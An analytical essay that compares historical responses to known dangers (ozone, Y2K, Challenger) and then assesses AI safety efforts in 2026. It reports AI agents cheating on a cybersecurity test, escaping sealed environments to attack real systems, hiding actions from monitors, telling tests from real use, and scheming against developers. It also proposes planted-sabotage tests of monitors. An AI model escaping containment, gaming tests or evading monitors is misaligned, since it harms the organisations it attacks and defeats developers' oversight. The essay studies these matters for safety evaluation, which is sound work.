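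NASA kept flying the space shuttle after finding damage to the rubber rings that sealed its booster joints. The damage recurred on later flights, but those shuttles returned safely, and tests suggested that a ring could lose a good deal of rubber and still seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage that broke the rules, studied it, decided that the risk was acceptable, and treated that decision as the new standard when they found slightly worse damage. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the procedures, including those for analysing known problems, and she rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

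In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company had a team working on the seals by then, but Boisjoly complained that it lacked support. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch the next morning because freezing weather was forecast and the rubber seals worked poorly in the cold. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

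The evidence looked less clear that evening than it does now. The engineers had seen gas leak past a ring on the coldest flight so far, but also on a warm one, and they didn't show the flights with no damage. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, every launch below 61°F (16°C) had damaged the rings, compared with four of the 21 warmer launches. Experts had discussed the danger for years without making this comparison, which would have shown it clearly.

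NASA resumed shuttle flights after 32 months with a redesigned joint, which didn't fail in the remaining 110 flights. But it did less to correct its habit of accepting known problems that hadn't yet caused a disaster. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights, and NASA had come to accept that too. In 2003, a piece of foam hit *Columbia* during launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break apart on re-entry.

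At NASA, small failures came before the loss of the shuttle Challenger and made people more confident, whereas optimists about AI expect small failures to come first and give people time to react. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

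### What helped and what didn't

Five conditions often come up when people explain why one known problem was solved and another wasn't. The table shows how far each condition held.

| Condition | Ozone | Year-2000 bug | Climate | Psychology | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people or organisations had to act | Yes, at first | No, but each could fix its own systems | No | No | Yes |
| A cheap substitute or repair | Yes, once companies looked for one | Expensive, but cheaper than failure | Only recently | No, larger samples cost time and money | A delay was fairly cheap, a new joint less so |
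| A fixed deadline | Yes, set by treaty | Yes, set by the calendar | Only targets that countries can miss | No | No, and the launch date pushed the other way |
| A measurable target | Yes | Yes, since engineers could test with later dates | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The costs of failure fell on those who could act | Partly | Yes | Mostly on other people, later | No | Mostly on the crew |

A measurable target doesn't solve a problem by itself. Scientists measure carbon dioxide to a fraction of a part per million, and Cohen gave psychologists an exact number to aim for. Measurement helps mainly when somebody is already under pressure to act, and it also helps people enforce agreements. Parties to the Montreal Protocol know that some country's reports of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, must be wrong, because scientists find more of it in the air than countries report producing. Even so, the parties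 failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in November 2026.

A known problem can also go unaddressed when only a few people need to act. A handful of managers could have postponed the *Challenger* launch with a phone call. They were not going to be on board themselves, and they worried about the schedule and about how much proof was needed to stop a launch.

Who is harmed by failure seems to matter more. A bank that ignored the year-2000 bug risked losing its own records and customers, so even bankers who cared about nobody else had reason to pay for repairs. When the harm falls on other people, somebody has to change the incentives. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and psychology journals are starting to do it by accepting studies before the results are in. Five cases are far too few to test five conditions, and it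 is easy to find a pattern that fits once the outcomes are known, so these conditions are better treated as things to check than as a formula.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Few companies now train the most capable AI models. Most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for four of them, and the specialised chips needed for training come from a few manufacturers. AI resembles the ozone problem in this respect. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that rivals can match the best models within months, and many companies let anyone download theirs. If a dangerous ability is easy to copy, the number of people who have to be careful will grow every year, and a treaty that works with a few companies might not work with hundreds.

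The disagreement about substitutes is partly about what AI is for. Some researchers propose getting most of the benefits from narrower systems, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, or from systems that answer questions but don't act. AI companies are betting that customers want general agents that can do a whole job, and a program that only answers questions can't replace such an agent. DuPont's history suggests that companies might find safer designs if they expected governments to require them. However, the chemists knew they needed a gas that cooled as well as CFCs without carrying long-lasting chlorine into the stratosphere. Nobody can yet describe so simply what would make a superhuman AI safe.

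Programmers working on the Y2K bug in 1995 knew how long they had, but AI has no fixed deadline, because researchers disagree by decades about when very powerful AI will arrive. AI companies do have deadlines for product launches and share sales, but these are more like *Challenger*'s launch date, which created pressure to proceed despite a known fault, than like the Y2K deadline for fixing one.

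People disagree about whether AI safety has a measurable target. Regulators can measure the computing power that goes into a model, and testers can count how often it tries to avoid being switched off. Optimists expect such tests to keep improving, while critics worry about models that behave well only when they are being tested. Ozone scientists never had this problem, because measuring the chlorine in the stratosphere doesn't change it.

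AI companies bear some of the harm from everyday failures. A company loses customers if its chatbot insults them, and the attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI. Optimists can add that the head of an AI company would die in an extinction like everyone else, which gives him a stronger personal motive to be careful than NASA's managers had. But most of the loss from an extinction would fall on people outside the company, and no insurer or court could make it pay afterwards, so this collective action problem is closer to climate change than to the year-2000 bug.

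The small number of companies looks like the most favourable condition for AI, but it may not last. Incentives mattered most in the five cases, and AI companies have good incentives to prevent small accidents but poor incentives to prevent the largest ones.

### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

On World Ozone Day in 2025, UN secretary-general António Guterres said of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, that "when nations heed the warnings of science, progress is possible", according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). This one example is enough to prove him right, but it doesn't show how often progress happens, because people celebrate the treaty for having gone unusually well. WMO calls it one of the rare treaties to achieve universal ratification.

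Pessimists also choose their examples selectively. Disasters lead to official inquiries and books, while a prevented disaster may be recorded only in a maintenance log. If NASA had grounded the shuttle in 1985 and replaced the joints, few people today would have heard of O-rings. Some would probably say that the engineers had overreacted, as some people say about the response to the year-2000 bug.

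This can badly distort estimates of the success rate. Suppose experts learn of 1,000 dangers, and people deal with 900 in time but the other 100 end badly. If 1% of the successes and 30% of the failures become famous, historians will have 9 famous successes and 30 famous failures to write about. Their readers would think that people fail to deal with about three-quarters of known dangers, when the true figure is a tenth. If dramatic successes were easier to remember than slow failures, the error would run the other way. Nobody knows which effect is larger, or whether the same one is larger in every field.

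The five cases here are famous as well, and people would disagree about how many were successes. A strict judge would count only the year-2000 bug. A more generous one would add ozone, because the treaty came in time to prevent the worst, and perhaps psychology, because it is improving. A sceptic about the bug would not count it. People could therefore report a success rate anywhere from zero to 60% from the same facts.

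A better estimate would need the representative sample of past warnings, including the dull ones, that one of Schubert's readers had in mind. Someone would have to collect the warnings as experts made them, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

### What discussion is worth as evidence

Even without knowing the true success rate, outsiders can use Bayes' rule to work out how much they should learn from hearing that experts discuss a problem. By this rule, evidence should change your mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

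Suppose that people handle 40% of serious problems in time. Experts discuss 90% of the problems that people handle and 60% of the ones they don't. (These figures are invented.) Out of 100 problems, the numbers would be:

| | Handled in time | Not handled in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Experts discuss the problem | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Funded and enforced measures exist | 28 | 6 | 34 |

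Before you know anything about a problem, the chance that people will handle it in time is 40%. If you then learn that experts discuss it, you know it is one of the 72 problems in the second row. People handle 36 of those in time, so the chance rises to 50%.

The optimist is right that discussion is a good sign, but it is a weak one because experts also discuss most of the problems that nobody handles. In this example, you would learn more from silence, since people handle only 4 of the 28 problems that experts don't discuss, or about 14%. Hearing that experts in some field never discuss a serious danger should therefore worry you more than hearing that they do should comfort you.

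Now suppose you learn instead that governments or companies have funded measures against the problem and that somebody enforces them. Such measures exist for 70% of the handled problems (28 of 40) and 10% of the unhandled ones (6 of 60). Of the 34 problems with such measures, 28 are handled, so the chance that this problem is handled rises from 40% to about 82%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers as odds. The odds that people will handle the problem start at 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. You then multiply them by how many times as common the evidence is among handled problems as among unhandled ones. Discussion is 1.5 times as common (90% ÷ 60%), which makes the odds even. Funded and enforced measures are 7 times as common (70% ÷ 10%), which makes the odds 14 to 3.

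Real problems won't have these exact numbers, but the ratio matters more. In a field whose members discuss everything, the ratio for discussion is close to 1, so hearing them discuss a problem is almost no evidence that it is being handled. Measures can lose their value as evidence too. Most countries, for example, have climate pledges that they can miss without a penalty. If half of the 60 unhandled problems had measures that looked funded and enforced but changed little, those 30 would pass the test along with the same 28 handled ones. Passing would then raise the chance that a problem is handled only from 40% to 48%, slightly less than expert discussion does.

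## What the AI field has done about its own warnings

AI researchers have known about the danger for years and have done much of the analysis. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how general-purpose AI could do harm and how people could manage the risks. More than 100 experts provided guidance, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR studied the risk that AI agents pose inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

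The three later stages are more doubtful. The work needs enough people and money, the remedies have to work, and companies and governments have to adopt them in time.

### Papers, people and money

About 2% of AI research is on safety, according to a study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The share was 5% for American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for China (Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*). The observatory had to write its own definition because safety research has no authoritative journal or single category in the main research archives (Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*).

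Newer figures from conference papers are more encouraging. A language model classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by title and abstract, and the share it labeled as safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The share grew about 60% a year, and at that pace it would pass one-third in 2029. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and researchers can make an ordinary paper look like a safety paper by adding a fashionable word to the abstract. Still, researchers' interest in safety has clearly grown faster than the field as a whole.

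In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also urged large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that 1–3% of AI publications at the time were about safety.

A share of papers can't be compared directly with a share of a budget. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing power for research and $2 billion on researchers, and safety gets 4% of the computing power and 15% of the researchers. The company could truthfully cite the 15% and a critic the 4%, but safety's share of the whole budget is 6.2% ($620 million of $10 billion). The request in *Science* would require about $3.3 billion.

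Company publications are an unreliable way to estimate any of these shares. *Safety blogs*, an analysis that sorts three laboratories' output by title, found only 59 blog posts from OpenAI between 2016 and 2025, but 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. A laboratory that published its safety work and kept everything else secret would appear to work almost entirely on safety.

Estimates of the number of safety researchers vary even more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working on AGI and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. In 2025, Stephen McAleese added up the estimated staff of safety organisations and got about 1,100 people, roughly 600 of them in technical work. A broader definition would give a much larger number. The observatory's Research Almanac lists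 646 English-language safety articles with an author at Carnegie Mellon University between 2019 and 2024, or more than 100 a year. One university could hardly produce that many if fewer than 200 people worldwide worked on safety, so the film's figure must rest on a much narrower definition than the observatory's.

Spending figures are harder to find. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or an average of at least $400 million a year combined. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. If they spent $200 billion of that in one year, $400 million would be 0.2% of it. That percentage exaggerates the imbalance in research, because data centres also serve paying customers and the pledge may not cover everything Anthropic spends on safety.

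None of these counts comes close to one-third. But we can't tell from them how much is enough, because a third of a budget would be wasteful for an easy problem and might be too little for a very hard one.

### Three promises

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Within a year, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received anything close to a fifth. Even the full amount would be only 1.25% of OpenAI's computing power in 2027 if the company's total doubled every year.

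Anthropic made a more detailed promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The five worried developers in the earlier example skipped their precaution for the same reason. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, so the promise was most likely to matter in the situation that led the company to withdraw it.

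The new version requires Anthropic to publish a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review. Anthropic (2026) said these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. METR has since reviewed several of the risk reports, so the company has done at least part of what it promised instead. Many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision since February. Revising the policy every five weeks lets Anthropic keep up with a fast-moving technology, but it also means the policy can't hold the company to anything it no longer wants to do.

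The third promise came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks saying which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

Companies have done better at publishing safety frameworks than at keeping to the limits they set. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged each to publish a full framework. The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend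 on what their competitors do.

### A C+ for the best company

For the AI Safety Index, a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to preparation for existential dangers. They worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer gave every company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

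Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. These scores earned Anthropic a C+ and the other two a C (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. No company got higher than a C− for it, most got a D or lower, and panellists called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate".

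The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it chose the panel. Two of the seven reviewers, Russell and Krueger, have long warned about extinction. A panel of sceptics might have given higher grades or left out existential safety. But harsh grading lowers every company's grade, so the index is better evidence of which companies do more, and which area they neglect, than of whether the best company does enough. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the most dramatic events of the year.

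### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had also reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' real systems.

The standard safety test would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Outside evaluators used to examine mainly finished models, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it has an interest in deeper access, but the timing supports its argument.

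In August, OpenAI paused training of its frontier models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

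During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moving from one system to another and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

This is the reaction optimists predicted. Small failures frightened the companies, which gave up time and at least one product to deal with them. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and each ended when OpenAI itself decided its repairs were good enough. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected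 its working safeguards, but the two reviewers have not checked the repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

There were also more incidents than the famous ones. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

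### Outsiders inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access. By late November, the company had largely kept that promise, though with only one organisation. Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, which by then had made narrower arrangements with four organisations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove certain details, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it had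 to remove.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and fewer rights to publish. It also pays Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they do other significant business with.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work secretly against their developers, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

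The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

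Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, and should also say plainly that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

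The month before, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less.

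METR's study of how fast Anthropic is moving shows what evaluators can learn when they have deep access. It began before the September promises, and Anthropic treats it as separate from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but is very unsure of that number (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It saw no sign of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the next 12 months, but it also has little confidence in that conclusion.

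Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace during the study, and METR mostly measured what had happened before then. He also wanted companies to slow down together, so it would be unfair to conclude that he ignored his own advice. The result confirms one of his reasons for concern, because it comes from outsiders who had seen data on unreleased models.

The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepts that this makes the study harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, and if so, outsiders can't fully check a company's claims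 without making the race worse. Letting evaluators read everything but publish only some of it is a reasonable compromise, as long as the company doesn't choose the evaluators.

### An accord without penalties and laws with small ones

On 29 September, the leading American AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November programme. But the accord's standard is much lower than Altman's, because a company can comply while choosing a friendly auditor and limiting what the auditor sees.

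California, New York and the European Union have also passed binding laws. The companies' own safety frameworks became a foundation for these laws, according to GovAI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could start imposing these fines in August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

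California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It can fine them at most $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice. The law protects the public against a company that secretly breaks its promises, but each company writes its own framework, so it can legally weaken its pledge to pause by publishing the weaker version and explaining the change.

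Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of them legally required. That is still a fair description. In terms of the 100-problem example, AI safety has funded measures, but hardly anyone outside Europe can enforce them with substantial penalties.

### Whether the remedies work

Current models probably pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says so, and METR agrees about the risk from automated research for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

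Risk may be low today because the safeguards are good, or because the models are too weak to do much harm even if the safeguards fail. In the second case, today's low risk is no longer reassuring once a more capable model arrives, and METR's study suggests that Anthropic's next models are arriving sooner. The incidents of 2026 point towards the second explanation. Agents escaped from environments that their developers had meant to seal, and nobody died, mainly because of the agents' capabilities and goals.

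Research on remedies has usefully revealed problems, including one with a standard training method. Apollo and OpenAI have tested ways to train models not to scheme, which means covertly working against their developers. They also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what appears likely to please their graders over what users ask for.

Other remedies depend on seeing what a model is doing, either by examining its internal workings or by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The AI Safety Index panel questioned the industry's reliance on these methods because "detection is not prevention". Detection is still useful if somebody responds to it, so the objection is strongest where a company has no plan for what to do when it detects a problem.

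Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Karnofsky worried that a model might behave well only until its test ended. Researchers now have evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, but they still don't know whether a future model would use that ability to hide something serious.

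### One record, two verdicts

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the field has done enough, because they differ on how much work is left and how much time there is to do it.

Suppose safety researchers do 10 units of useful work this year, and 30% more each year after that. In three years they will have done about 40 units (10 + 13 + 16.9), and in 15 years about 1,670. Suppose the problem takes 30 units to solve if it is easy and 1,000 if it is hard.

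| | Dangerous AI arrives in 3 years | Dangerous AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| The problem takes 30 units | Solved in time | Solved in time |
| The problem takes 1,000 units | 4% done | Solved in time |

People who disagree about how hard the problem is and how soon dangerous AI will arrive are judging the same safety work and the same growth in it. Someone who thinks the problem is easy, or that dangerous AI is distant, can be calm. Only a person who believes that the problem is both hard and near, as Hubinger and Coxon do, has to conclude that the field is failing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more time and more manageable problems, so the pauses and new evaluators of 2026 look to them like an industry learning to handle a technology, even if they want governments to do more.

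Anyone in the bottom-left box should also find the growth in safety papers less reassuring than it looks. Doubling this year's work to 20 units, with the same growth afterwards, would raise the total after three years from 40 units to 80, which is only 8% of what a hard problem requires. Postponing dangerous AI from year 3 to year 15 would help far more, because it would turn the failure into a success without adding researchers.

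AI may also speed up safety research. If it doubled the speed of everything, dangerous AI would arrive in half the time, but safety researchers would get twice as much done each year and might finish just as much before then. Some of the work doesn't speed up, though, because parliaments take as long as ever to pass laws and people can't observe five years of a model's behaviour in one. Safety work could also speed up less than other AI research because its results are harder to check. METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks whose answers a computer can check immediately.

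### Measurements that could separate them

Both sides can accept any count of papers, researchers or signatures and still disagree. A better measurement would show whether the problem is getting easier or harder as models improve.

One way is to plant sabotage. Evaluators would train or instruct some agents to attempt forbidden actions, such as copying data out or switching off a monitor, during ordinary work inside a company, and record how many attempts the company's safeguards miss. If monitors caught all 300 planted attempts, the evaluators could be about 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 1%, because a system that missed 1% of attempts would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

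Even a 1% miss rate could be too high. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and attempt sabotage in one out of every 10,000. Safeguards that missed 1% of those 100 daily attempts would miss an average of one a day. Whether this mattered would depend on how much damage a single missed attempt could do, which grows with the model's abilities.

The trend would be more informative than any single result. If evaluators repeated the test on each new generation of models, with saboteurs as capable as the newest model, people who think the problem is easy should expect the miss rate to fall as the tools improve. People who think it is hard should expect it to rise as the models get better at hiding. Three or four generations might be enough to see which way it was going, and at the present pace that could take about two years. (A planted saboteur is only a stand-in for a model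 that schemes on its own, so a falling rate would be good news rather than proof.)

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims precisely, that outsiders try to prove them false, and that the public see the results. One of the four claims in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It is a good claim because one clear counterexample would refute it. Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

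METR could measure how near the danger is by repeating its study of Anthropic every six months. If the speed-up rose from 2x to 3x, that would support those who expect AI to take over its own development soon, while a fall back to 1.3x would support those who expect obstacles. METR would have to rely on data about the models, because employees' impressions are a poor guide. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

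One test of adoption is whether a company changes course when it crosses a threshold it set for itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In early November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against that policy, along with new safety measures. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra and continues at the same speed, the threshold will have described its progress without changing its pace. If it slows down while its competitors don't, it will have done what it said in February no company could be expected to do.
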